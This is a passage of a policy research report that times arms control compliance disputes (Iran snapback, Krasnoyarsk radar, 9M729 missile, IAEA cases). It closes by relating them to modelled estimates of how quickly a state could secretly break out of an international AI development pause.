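No resolution to keep the sanctions lifted had passed, so by the American reading they had returned automatically. The other Council members disregarded the US notification, and the sanctions stayed lifted in practice. Snapback could not be vetoed and did not need a majority to support sanctions, but it failed because it still depended on the Council accepting that the country triggering it was entitled to do so.

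### Talks in 2021 and 2022, then a long wait

Joe Biden's election gave the E3 another reason to wait. From April 2021 to August 2022 they negotiated with Iran, Russia and China over an American return to the deal and Iran's return to compliance. In March 2022, when a text was essentially ready, Borrell paused the talks "due to external factors". He presented a final version in August. The E3 say that Iran rejected both texts.

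The complaint of January 2020 was still open in September 2023, when the E3 told Borrell that Iran had been in breach since 2019 and that the procedure had not resolved it. On 6 October, after consulting the parties, he confirmed that the issue "remained unresolved". The E3 and the EU then kept some of their own sanctions that the deal required them to lift that month. This modest penalty came 45 months after the complaint. UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme expired on schedule the same month.

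The E3's patience was easy to justify until August 2022, because an American return to the deal was possible and snapback would have wrecked the talks. Their waiting over the next three years is harder to defend, because the talks had collapsed and Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The E3 could still argue that snapback would add little economic pressure, since American sanctions had already ended most trade with Iran, and that Iran might respond by leaving the NPT. They could trigger snapback only once, and the option did not expire until October 2025, so in any given month they had a reason to wait.

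### The expiry date

By mid-2025 the E3 had only months left to trigger snapback. In July, a few weeks after the Board's finding and the bombing, they offered to extend the deadline for a limited period if Iran resumed talks with the United States, restored the inspectors' access and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the E3 complained that Iran had not answered and set a deadline of the end of August. A meeting in Geneva on 25 August failed, and three days later the E3 notified the Security Council.

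Snapback takes 30 days, so the E3 had to give notice by mid-September to complete it before the option expired on 18 October. If they had let it expire, any new UN sanctions would have needed an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Security Council Report's *Closed Consultations on the Invocation of the “Snapback” Mechanism* (2025) adds that the E3 acted in August partly because they wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council presidency in October.

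| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal | |
| May 2019 | Iran announces that it will stop keeping some commitments | |
| July 2019 | The IAEA begins to report breaches | Violation and detection |
| 14 January 2020 | The E3 trigger the dispute procedure | First formal complaint |
| 24 January 2020 | The parties extend the timeline | |
| 20 August 2020 | The United States tries to trigger snapback | |
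| April 2021 to August 2022 | The parties negotiate a return to the deal | |
| October 2023 | The E3 and the EU keep sanctions they were due to lift | Response (limited) |
| July 2025 | The E3 offer to extend the snapback deadline | |
| 28 August 2025 | The E3 notify the Security Council | Finding |
| 19 September 2025 | The Council rejects a resolution to keep sanctions lifted | |
| 26 September 2025 | The Council rejects a six-month extension | |
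| 28 September 2025 | UN sanctions return | Response |

No member had proposed the required resolution within ten days, so South Korea, which held the presidency, put it forward. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations record. The resolution fell five votes short, so the E3 did not need a veto. The reversed vote still decided the outcome, because Russia or China would have vetoed an ordinary resolution to impose sanctions, even if the nine members that voted against this one had given it the minimum nine votes it needed.

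Russia and China made their own proposal to extend the deal and Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026. An early Russian draft would also have barred the Council from acting on Iran during the extension, which would have blocked snapback. They dropped that clause but still asked nothing of Iran in return. The Council rejected the draft on 26 September by the same count.

A compromise may have been closer than the votes suggest. Davenport reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that he and the French had made progress on a framework for an extension but that France could not get American approval. The E3 said Iran had never engaged seriously with their offer. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September, when it was still the evening of the 27th in New York, so sources give both dates.

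The Security Council stage took exactly the 30 days that the resolution allowed, but the stage before it, which the deal limited to 35 days, took 2,053 days. If the finding is dated instead to January 2020, when the E3 first formally stated that Iran was not meeting its commitments, almost the whole delay falls between the finding and the response.

The time limits on the talks had much less effect than the expiry date. The parties could waive the time limits by agreeing to a statement from Borrell, and they did so within ten days. Only a new Council resolution could move the expiry date, which forced the E3, after years of delay, to decide within a few weeks whether to restore UN sanctions.

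### From one year to less than a week

Before the deal, American officials had put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal aimed to extend it to a year, which would give other countries time to detect a rush to build a bomb and respond. If a dispute took the full 65 days, they would still have had about 300 days left.

Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a country runs, how good they are, and the uranium it starts with. Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium goes into the first few per cent of enrichment, so a country with a large stock of partly enriched uranium has already done much of it. The deal therefore limited Iran's stockpile as well as its centrifuges.

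The E3's notification, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), compares two IAEA reports on Iran's enriched uranium. The stockpile grew from 372 kilograms in November 2019 to 8,413 kilograms in May 2025, more than 22 times as much. The May 2025 total included 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Iran was also running thousands of advanced centrifuges that the deal prohibited.

The estimates fell accordingly:

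- In January 2021 Antony Blinken, about to become US secretary of state, cited public reporting of three to four months.
- In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress it was about 12 days.
- In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated probably less than a week.

At the start of 2021, then, the full 65 days would still have been shorter than Iran's breakout time. Two years later, even the final 30 days in the Security Council were more than twice as long as Kahl's estimate of that time. The E3 had waited so long that the procedure, which had not changed, could no longer finish before a breakout.

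This comparison is harsh on the E3 in one respect. Sanctions cannot physically stop a country from enriching uranium, and if Iran had rushed to build a bomb, other governments would probably not have waited for a Security Council vote. Snapback suited the breach Iran committed, which was to build up its programme slowly and openly over six years. It might have made Iran stop earlier, when there was less to give up.

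All these estimates predate the bombing of June 2025. By the time the E3 gave their notification, Iran probably could not have produced a bomb's worth of uranium within days.

### Was the notification valid?

Iran, Russia and China say that snapback never took effect and that Resolution 2231 expired as planned on 18 October 2025. Araghchi wrote to the Council in July 2025 that the E3 had lost their status as participants through "flagrant violations" of their own commitments. He meant that they had failed to deliver the promised trade after the United States left the deal, sided with Washington, and kept sanctions they should have lifted. Russia added that the E3 had not exhausted the dispute procedure.

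The E3 replied in detail in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025). They said that they had never left the deal, that Borrell had acknowledged their complaint on the day they made it, and that years of talks had followed, including talks on the two texts that Iran rejected. They argued that the expiry clause no longer applied because snapback was complete before 18 October.

Iran's argument about the E3's status as participants looks weak. The United States had announced in 2018 that it was leaving the deal, while the E3 stayed in and set up a channel for trade with Iran. The resolution also names all three as participants, which would be enough under the reading the United States put forward in 2020, though most of the Council rejected that reading. Iran can fairly complain that the E3 kept sanctions in place in 2023, but by then Iran had been breaking the deal for four years.

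Russia's argument is stronger. Paragraph 37 of the deal required the accuser to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure, and the E3 never took their complaint through the steps in order. The EU's chronology mentions no advisory board. In 2020 the parties extended the first stage without setting an end date, which kept the dispute out of the Security Council that year but gave Russia something to object to in 2025.

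Even so, the E3 have the stronger case. Resolution 2231 is the binding text, and it only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's own procedure. A participant starts the 30 days by notifying the Council of what it *believes* to be significant non-performance. Under paragraph 9, the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have returned. After five and a half years, another 35 days of meetings would probably have contributed little.

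### Restored but poorly enforced

The UN sanctions are formally back in full. The UN Secretariat notified all member states and put the sanctions lists back online. Iran must again suspend enrichment, and other countries may not sell it arms or help its nuclear and missile programmes. Within days, the EU restored the sanctions it had lifted under the deal.

Davenport had expected the restored UN sanctions to have little economic effect, because American sanctions already deterred most companies. She thought the arms embargo would matter more because it would make Iranian drone sales to Russia illegal, but she warned that Russia and China might ignore the sanctions. The Security Council relies on its members to carry out its decisions and has few ways to compel them.

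So far Russia and China have mainly obstructed the bodies meant to oversee the sanctions. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that they again refused to recognise the committee in charge, which effectively stopped its work. The UN secretary-general proposed members for the panel of experts, but the Council never approved them (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The panel had therefore existed for a year without starting work when the veto of September 2026 ended it.

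Under the 2015 deal, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block the return of UN sanctions, but any of them could still veto the decisions needed to enforce those sanctions.

Russia and China have had less success in keeping Iran off the Council's agenda. In the summer of 2026 Russia demanded a vote on whether the Council could hold its regular meeting on Resolution 2231. It lost 11 to two and could not use its veto because the vote was procedural. The transcript, United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, also shows how the restored sanctions could still be useful. On 17 June the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum that provided for diluting Iran's enriched uranium under IAEA supervision and for a final agreement within 60 days. France told the Council that it would consider lifting the UN sanctions only after such an agreement was in place and being carried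 out. By mid-September the 60 days had passed, the war was at a stalemate and the sanctions were still in force.

On 1 October 2026, Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that the United States wanted a new body to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. After Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea with a veto in 2024, a group of countries set up their own monitoring team. A similar team for Iran might include the United States and the E3.

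## Where the time went, and how other disputes compare

The four disputes ran under very different rules, but three of them took about six years: from the first complaint about the Krasnoyarsk radar to the Soviet admission, from the first complaint about the 9M729 missile to the end of the INF Treaty, and from the E3's complaint about Iran to the return of UN sanctions.

Disputes of similar length can be delayed at very different stages, so the table below splits each dispute into stages. It shows the rounded number of months each stage took and the events that mark its start and end. Where sources give only the year of an event, the count assumes the middle of that year. A response counts only if the accuser aimed it at the violation in dispute. This excludes Reagan's May 1986 decision to stop observing older limits on strategic weapons, which *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*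 (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) calls "only loosely linked" to the radar.

| Dispute | Violation to detection | Detection to complaint | Complaint to finding | Finding to response | Response to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 48 (start of building to satellite detection) | 0–5 (satellite detection to Ellis's request for a halt) | 14–19 (Ellis's request to Reagan's report of February 1985) | 41 (Reagan's report to the refusal to conclude a strategic arms treaty) | 15 (refusal to the public Soviet admission) |
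| 9M729 missile | 36 (first flight test to the conclusion that the missile was ground-launched) | 23 (that conclusion to the first approach to Russia) | 14 (first approach to the State Department's report) | 40 (report to the first measures aimed at the missile) | 20 (first measures to the end of the treaty) |
| Iran, first finding | 133 (undeclared uranium import to the exile group's disclosure) | 1 (disclosure to ElBaradei's question) | 36 (question to the Board's vote) | 15 (vote to the first UN sanctions) | 103 (first sanctions to the JCPOA) |
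| Iran, second finding | Over 180 (secret work of the early 2000s or before to the samples at Turquzabad) | 16 at most (samples to the Board's first resolution) | 60 at least (first resolution to the Board's vote) | 18 so far (vote to December 2026, with no new sanctions) | Open |
| Snapback | 0 (Iran announced its breaches and the IAEA measured them) | 6 (first IAEA report of a breach to the E3's complaint) | 67 (complaint to the E3's notification) | 1 (notification to the return of sanctions) | 14 so far (return of sanctions to December 2026) |

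Some of these dates are debatable. The Soviets finished demolishing the radar well after they admitted to it, and Koch and colleagues follow the case until 1993. Using that end date would add at least three years to the last stage. The JCPOA limited Iran's enrichment without ending it, so on a strict reading of the Security Council's demands, the first Iranian dispute was never resolved.

Israel's attack in June 2025 does not count here as a response to the Board's second finding because it was not part of the IAEA's procedure. Counting it would cut the 18 months to one day. The UN sanctions of September 2025 appear only in the snapback row because they were a response to breaches of the JCPOA.

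The first column has the longest waits and is also the least certain. Inspectors often needed outside help to detect anything, as they did with Natanz and Turquzabad. In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, Patrick Roberts found that the IAEA itself detected the violation in only one of the cases he reviewed, North Korea.

### Waiting before the finding or after it

In both disputes with Moscow, the United States made its finding within 19 months of complaining, then took about 40 months to respond. In the three Iranian cases, most of the delay came before the finding, which governments took 36, at least 60 and 67 months to reach after the first complaint.

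The reason may be what a finding triggers. Reagan and Obama could accuse Moscow of a violation without committing to a response, and they did so fairly early, but then had no response ready. A finding by the IAEA's Board moves a state's case towards the Security Council, and a snapback notification starts a 30-day countdown to sanctions, so governments that did not yet want those consequences put off the finding or notification.

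Five rows are too few to establish this pattern, and three of them concern the same country. The snapback row also fits only if we count the August 2025 notification as the finding, rather than the January 2020 complaint. But if the pattern is real, attaching an automatic penalty to a finding could lead governments to delay making one.

Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, stress another difference between the two disputes with Moscow. Both governments understood what the argument over Krasnoyarsk was about, because anyone could see where the radar stood. They never agreed on the facts about the 9M729, since Washington did not release its evidence. This may help explain why the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended with the radar's demolition and the 9M729 dispute with the end of the INF Treaty. It does not seem to have affected how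 long the disputes lasted, because both took almost exactly the same time from complaint to end.

### Required time and chosen time

Very little of this time was compulsory. Under the ABM Treaty, the United States might have had to wait up to six months for the next session of the Standing Consultative Commission, but no rule delayed its response after that. The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, but the notice period came after the first response. The JCPOA and Resolution 2231 together allowed for 65 days.

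The IAEA's Statute sets no minimum time. Safeguards agreements oblige the Board to give the accused state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it (Findlay 2015, *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*), but they do not define what is reasonable. The Board can move fast, as it did with North Korea. The Director General reported noncompliance on 31 March 1993, the Board made its finding the next day, and the report reached the Security Council five days later, on 6 April. That last step took months in both Iranian disputes.

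It would be unfair to treat all the remaining time as a choice, because accusers also need time to gather evidence. The next table generously counts as evidence-gathering every month until the American finding on the 9M729, until ElBaradei's detailed report of November 2003, and until Grossi's comprehensive report of May 2025. It includes no such time for the radar, whose location and direction were clear from the start, or for the breaches that Iran announced.

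| Dispute | Months from detection to response | Required by written rules | Allowance for evidence | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 60 | Up to 6 | 0 | At least 54 |
| 9M729 missile | 77 | 0 | 37 | 40 |
| Iran, first finding | 52 | Under 1 | 15 | At least 36 |
| Iran, second finding | 94 so far | Under 1 | 75 | At least 18 |
| Snapback | 74 | Up to 2 | 0 | At least 72 |

In every row, governments chose to spend far more time than the rules required. The search for evidence could account for most of the total only in the second Iranian dispute, and the time allowed for it there is almost certainly too large. The Board asked for the comprehensive report in November 2024, and the IAEA delivered it about six months later. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) notes that the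 sites it covered had been under investigation since 2019, so the Board could probably have asked for such an assessment much sooner. Iran also caused part of the delay.

The delays that governments chose were sometimes useful. The Europeans used some of the time to secure a suspension of enrichment, and the Americans held out until a radar was demolished. Governments could also wait because, as Podvig and Woolf point out, negotiators normally design US-Russian treaties so that even after a significant violation, the other side has enough time to respond. The figures therefore come from governments that mostly believed they had years to act. They might have moved faster if they had feared a decisive loss within months, but the disputes in this table don't show whether they would have.

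### Five other disputes

The table below shows how long five more disputes took. Findlay, a former Australian diplomat who studied the IAEA's handling of noncompliance, supplies most of the dates for the nuclear disputes. A Pentagon paper, which Connor forwarded in the White House memorandum *SALT Compliance* (1976), covers the Soviet radar tests.

| Dispute | Main dates | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
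| Soviet SA-5 radar tests | First signals 1973; complaint February 1975; closed from late April 1975 | About 19 months to complain, then about 2 to settle | The tests stopped |
| North Korea's plutonium | Discrepancy mid-1992; finding 1 April 1993; deal with Washington October 1994 | 9 months to the finding, 28 to the deal | A freeze, with the discrepancy unexplained |
| Libya's nuclear programme | Announcement 19 December 2003; finding March 2004; IAEA closes the case September 2008 | 3 months to the finding, 57 to closure | Libya gave up the programme |
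| Syria's chemical weapons | Attack 21 August 2013; US-Russian plan 14 September; last declared chemicals leave 23 June 2014 | 24 days to the plan, 10 months to removal | Syria gave up its declared stock but not everything |
| Syria's reactor | Israel bombs it September 2007; US informs the IAEA April 2008; finding 9 June 2011 | 37 months from the US disclosure to the finding | Reactor destroyed, IAEA's questions unanswered |

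The SA-5 was a Soviet anti-aircraft system. If its radar could also track ballistic missiles, the Soviet Union might turn its air defences into a missile defence, so the ABM Treaty banned both sides from testing such radars "in an ABM mode". The United States detected a signal like the SA-5 radar's during missile tests in 1973 and linked it to missile flights in April 1974. By early 1975 US officials were reasonably confident about what they were seeing and complained in the Standing Consultative Commission that February.

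The Americans had taken almost as long to complain about the radar as they later did about the 9M729, but the radar activity stopped within weeks. The Soviets said they had used the radar only to take measurements on the test range, which the treaty allowed. In late April the Americans offered to treat the matter as closed, and the Soviets agreed.

One reason stopping was easy, according to the Pentagon's paper, is that the Soviet Union had other radars that could take the same measurements. The paper also leaves open the more troubling possibility that the Soviets had been collecting data for a missile defence and may have stopped because they had what they needed. The two sides did not agree on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant until November 1978. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* records one distinction they drew, that a missile merely passing through a radar's field of view did not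 count as tracked.

The IAEA reached the fastest contested finding in its history in North Korea. The country's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and inspectors arrived the next month. The IAEA analysed the plutonium North Korea had declared and found that it dated from a different time than North Korea claimed. In February 1993 the Board saw American satellite images of a trench leading from the plutonium laboratory to an underground waste tank. According to Findlay, no government had shared intelligence with the Board in this way before.

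Acting quickly did not resolve the dispute. China opposed a demand that North Korea comply, so the Security Council only "called upon" it to do so. The Board imposed its first penalty, a cut in technical assistance, 14 months after the finding, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactors and its plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The IAEA never resolved the discrepancy. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and a nuclear test in October 2006. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions that month, 13 and a half years after the Board reported the case.

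Libya's case looks quick only if the count starts with its public announcement. By then, Libya had worked on enriching uranium for more than a decade, apparently without the IAEA's knowledge, and had talked privately with Britain and the United States for months. Unusually, Libya agreed to give up the programme before the Board found it in noncompliance, so the finding confirmed an existing settlement.

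Syria's case barely counts as a compliance dispute, because Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when sarin killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus, although an older treaty, the Geneva Protocol, forbade the use of chemical weapons. After the United States threatened air strikes, Syria joined the convention within weeks and accepted a US-Russian plan to remove its stockpile by mid-2014. A joint mission of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons removed the stockpile despite a civil war. But inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration, and in April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

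Israel told the United States about Syria's reactor in 2006, but the United States didn't tell the IAEA until seven months after the reactor was bombed. By the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had razed the ruins and put up a new building. It claimed the site had been a missile facility and refused to show inspectors the debris. The Board eventually acted on the IAEA's assessment that the destroyed building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". The Security Council did nothing, and Russia argued that the reactor was not a threat because it no longer existed.

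Taken together, the Board's contested findings have become slower and more divisive:

| Finding | Months from detection to finding | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 9 | 28 | 2 |
| Iran, 2005 | 37 | 22 | 1 |
| Syria, 2011 | 37 | 17 | 6 |
| Iran, 2025 | 76 | 19 | 3 |

Syria's figure counts from when the IAEA heard about the reactor, and counting from Israel's discovery would make it more than four years. These are only four cases, and North Korea's was unusually clear because the evidence came from the IAEA's own samples. Findlay had already noticed the falling support in 2015, and reads it as evidence that the Board has become more political.

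### What the quick disputes had in common

A credible threat of force is the most obvious shared feature. The United States was preparing to strike Syria in 2013, and Libya made its announcement nine months after the invasion of Iraq. Findlay writes that Libya wanted reassurance that nobody would use the Board's report to the Security Council to justify military action. Koch and colleagues also credit the threat of force, along with diplomatic pressure and inducements, for the 1994 deal with North Korea. They compare that case with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, Iraq's evasion of UN disarmament resolutions after 1991, and the Krasnoyarsk radar. They conclude that in three of the four cases "the most effective inducement may be the threat of military action".

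Carrying out a threat of force has a worse record than making one. Koch and colleagues found that Iraq cooperated less after the American and British bombing of 1998, and more in November 2002, when it faced a possible invasion. Israel's attack on the Syrian reactor removed the danger but left the IAEA trying to investigate an empty site. The strikes of 2025 similarly left the agency unable to monitor Iran's uranium.

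The SA-5 dispute shows that a dispute can be settled quickly without a threat of force. In 1975 the Soviet Union was negotiating a new strategic arms agreement with Washington, and neither side had much to gain from a quarrel over a radar. Gorbachev later wanted such an agreement too, which helped end the Krasnoyarsk dispute. In every dispute here that ended in a settlement, the violator wanted a deal. But this is partly circular, since the main evidence that a government wanted a deal is often that it made one.

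How much a country must sacrifice to end a dispute is easier to judge in advance. To end the SA-5 dispute, the Soviets only had to stop using one radar during missile tests. Libya gave up an enrichment plant that was still at an early stage. Demolishing the Krasnoyarsk radar was a much larger sacrifice, as scrapping the 9M729 would have been once Russia had deployed it. The sacrifice tends to grow as a dispute continues, which may be one reason long disputes get longer.

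A dispute can settle quickly because the accuser asks for very little, not only because the violator gives way. The United States offered to close the SA-5 matter without knowing what the tests had been for. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, and the Board closed the discussion about three months later without a finding. The American ambassador had argued that the violation was not worth reporting to the Security Council.

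Koch and colleagues also suggest that agreements between two states are easier to enforce, because the radar dispute was the only success among their cases and the only purely bilateral one. The SA-5 dispute fits this idea, but the 9M729 dispute, which arose under a treaty that was bilateral in practice, does not. It was still unresolved when they published in June 2018.

### The disputes that left few records

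All four main disputes are famous largely because they were hard to settle, so they are a poor sample for estimating how long a typical dispute lasts. When two delegations clear up a question in a closed session, there is no ultimatum or vote, and often no public document.

Romania's case, for example, took about seven weeks. In April 1992 its new government asked the IAEA to inspect a laboratory where the previous regime had secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium. Inspectors came in early May, and by 17 June the Board had heard about the violation, accepted the correction and reported the case to the Security Council for information. Findlay found no mention of the case in the IAEA's safeguards statements for 1992 and 1993, or in an independent research group's detailed chronology of that year's verification work.

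Some violations never become disputes. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons prohibited Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably an important one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have kept. The United States chose not to contest it. Before the end of the year, the treaty's commission had agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's container with a red-painted box so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart.

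The best check on the selection problem may be the Pentagon paper of January 1976, because it lists all the compliance questions that the two sides had raised under the strategic arms agreements of 1972, including the dull ones. There were nine, five American and four Soviet:

- They closed three within about three months: the SA-5 tests, a growing Soviet habit of hiding weapons work from satellites, and leaks to the American press about the commission's meetings.
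- They moved one, about the size of a new Soviet missile, into the talks on the next treaty.
- The Soviets had let two drop for the time being, concerning old American missile silos and a radar in Alaska.
- Three were still open, including two that dated from 1973.

A third of the questions ended quickly, a much higher share than you would expect from the famous disputes. But most of them concerned ambiguous conduct rather than clear violations, and the paper was written to defend the administration's record against critics in Congress. It also describes a suspicion that the United States never raised with the Soviets. In the autumn of 1975 an American satellite detected flashes that might have been lasers aimed at blinding it, but analysts concluded that they were fires from broken gas pipelines.

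The IAEA's cases also varied in length. Findlay counts eight from 1991 to 2015 that led to special reports. The Board dealt with the Romanian, South Korean and Egyptian cases after a single report each. The Libyan and Syrian cases led to a limited number of reports, while those of Iraq, North Korea and Iran generated reports for more than a decade. The Iranian disputes are therefore among the longest.

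The four main disputes probably lasted much longer than the average dispute. They are a better guide to what happens when a government is determined to keep what it has built, because such a government will not stop after a private discussion in a commission. A state that secretly breaks an AI agreement to gain a decisive lead would presumably be that determined, unlike one that misreads a reporting rule. The sample also omits undetected violations, since nobody can measure their length.

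### What researchers have compiled

No dataset seems to record how long arms control disputes last. The nearest thing is Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, which covers agreements proposed since 1945. It records when states signed them and when they took effect, but not when anyone complained about compliance.

The comparative studies are small and choose their cases for different reasons. Koch and colleagues asked the same 12 questions about each of their four cases, covering matters such as the violator's motives, the accuser's unity and the penalties tried. Each case covers a period of 10 to 17 years. Koch and colleagues concede that studying only violations may skew their sample, but reply that agreements nobody ever violated "are rare indeed". That answers only part of the objection, because a fair sample would also include violations that governments settled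 quickly, and theirs has none.

Podvig and Woolf do include an easy case, the RS-24, and conclude that political commitment to arms control matters more than procedure. They acknowledge leaving out complaints that Moscow raised. Stefanovich (2020), replying to them, welcomes the analysis but adds that the history of disputes between the two countries is much richer than their examples suggest.

Court records are little help either, because states rarely take weapons disputes to outside bodies such as the International Court of Justice. UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, found this striking and suggested that arms control could learn from fields such as human rights and the environment.

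A proper dataset could start with the compliance reports that the US government has sent to Congress since 1984. Their main drawback is that the early reports dealt exclusively with Soviet violations, according to a US State Department review (2020), so they would date American accusations but not Soviet ones.

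## Estimates of how fast a state could break out of an AI agreement

American officials could estimate Iran's breakout time because they knew roughly how many centrifuges and how much uranium it had. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because nobody knows how much more computing power or research it would take to build a dangerous system. Published estimates, which come from models and scenarios, range from a little over one month to more than ten years.

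The estimates vary partly because they describe different kinds of violation. A country could resume developing stronger AI in its main data centres, either openly or in the hope that the other parties would notice too late. This would be fast but hard to hide. Or it could run a covert project on chips it had hidden before the inspectors arrived. That would be harder to detect but much slower, since the project would have only a small fraction of the country's computing power.

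### Catching up with a paused leader

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, and then the follower secretly restarts its normal programme at full strength. The results therefore fit a large-scale breakout better than a small hidden project.

The follower makes progress by doing its own research and by picking up knowledge the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. The speed of its research depends on its computing power and on how good its AI already is. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the follower catches up.

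In the simplest version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time T is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δG / a.

Here G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research when the leader stops.

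Suppose the follower is 100 units behind, gains 3.4 units a month through its own research, and closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month through diffusion. At first it gains 16.7 units a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued. But once the gap is 50 units, diffusion adds only 6.6 units a month, and by the end the follower gains little more than the 3.4 units from its own research. With these numbers, u is 3.9 and T is ln(4.9) / 0.133, or about 12 months, so the leader's six-month lead lasts about a year.

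In the full model, computing power also grows during the pause, while the AI systems stay frozen. Computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that waits before cheating therefore starts with more chips and catches up faster. The table gives the catch-up time in months for three followers, all six months behind.

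| Follower | Cheats at the start | Cheats after one year | Cheats after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in research, 81% of initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| Stronger in research, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Same computing power as the leader, no diffusion | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs less than six months to close a six-month gap, because it has more chips now than the leader had when it made the same progress.

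A detection standard that works at the start of a pause can therefore fail later. If inspectors take ten months to detect a secret advance, the leader has two months left to respond at the start of the pause. A year into the pause, the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before inspectors detected the advance.

### What the model assumes

The 12-month figure is an assumption of the model. Gan took it and the six-month lead from a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, then calculated how strong diffusion would have to be for both numbers to hold. Nobody has measured the real share of diffusion. In the simple version of the model, with the same catch-up time, the share would be 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

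Gan also assumes a growth rate for computing power, and assumes that an unpaused leader would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Doubling those 18 months only raises the catch-up time after two years from 5.74 to 5.80 months. The growth rate of computing power matters much more. The model's useful result is that catch-up time shrinks during a pause, whatever the starting figure, as long as the follower's research capacity keeps growing.

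It is also unclear whether being overtaken would be a disaster. Gan treats it as the loss of the leader's strategic position, but shows that a different definition changes the result. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the end to restart. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is ahead, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed. If only that last milestone were decisive, this breakout would fail. Overtaking matters if a country can exploit a temporary lead, for example by using it against its rival before either side reaches that milestone.

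If two countries have equally capable AI, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately, so the breakout time depends only on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Gan tests a lead equal to the progress a country would make in the first 12 months of unpaused development. Gaining that lead takes 12 months by definition at the start of a pause, but only 3.86 months two years into the pause.

Gan uses these times to work out how long both governments would think the agreement worth paying for. Each has to spend enough on monitoring to make cheating unattractive, which costs more as the response window shrinks. With payoffs Gan chose for illustration, they would pay only while the window was at least 6.89 months, which it is until month 18.9 of the pause. They would pay until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, and would never agree if it cost twice as much.

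At the start of the pause, the monitoring in this example would catch a cheating follower within the 12-month window only about 32 per cent of the time. That is enough to deter a government with Gan's payoffs, because it gains only somewhat more by cheating than by complying and loses a lot if caught. A leader that expected to lose everything if the breakout succeeded would presumably want a much higher chance of detection, and Gan gives a formula for the extra monitoring this would take.

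### A covert project on hidden chips

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. It calls this strategy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the two governments use the agreement to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

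Under the plan, each country declares its AI chips and moves them to data centres that the other can inspect. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* why the authors estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of the chips. Only a few companies design or make advanced chips, most sit in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records lead to many of the others.

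One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese project that runs on the rest. It has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power based on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. The project's computing power is therefore about 0.25% of the world total, equivalent to about 0.5% of the amount used for AI research.

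The scenario may give the project too little computing power. The same researchers estimate elsewhere that a well-run Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, with a middle estimate of about 0.5 per cent. With a world total of 200 million H100-equivalents, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a middle value of one million, twice what the project in the scenario has. But these are estimates of what China could set aside at the start, and inspectors might find some of it later.

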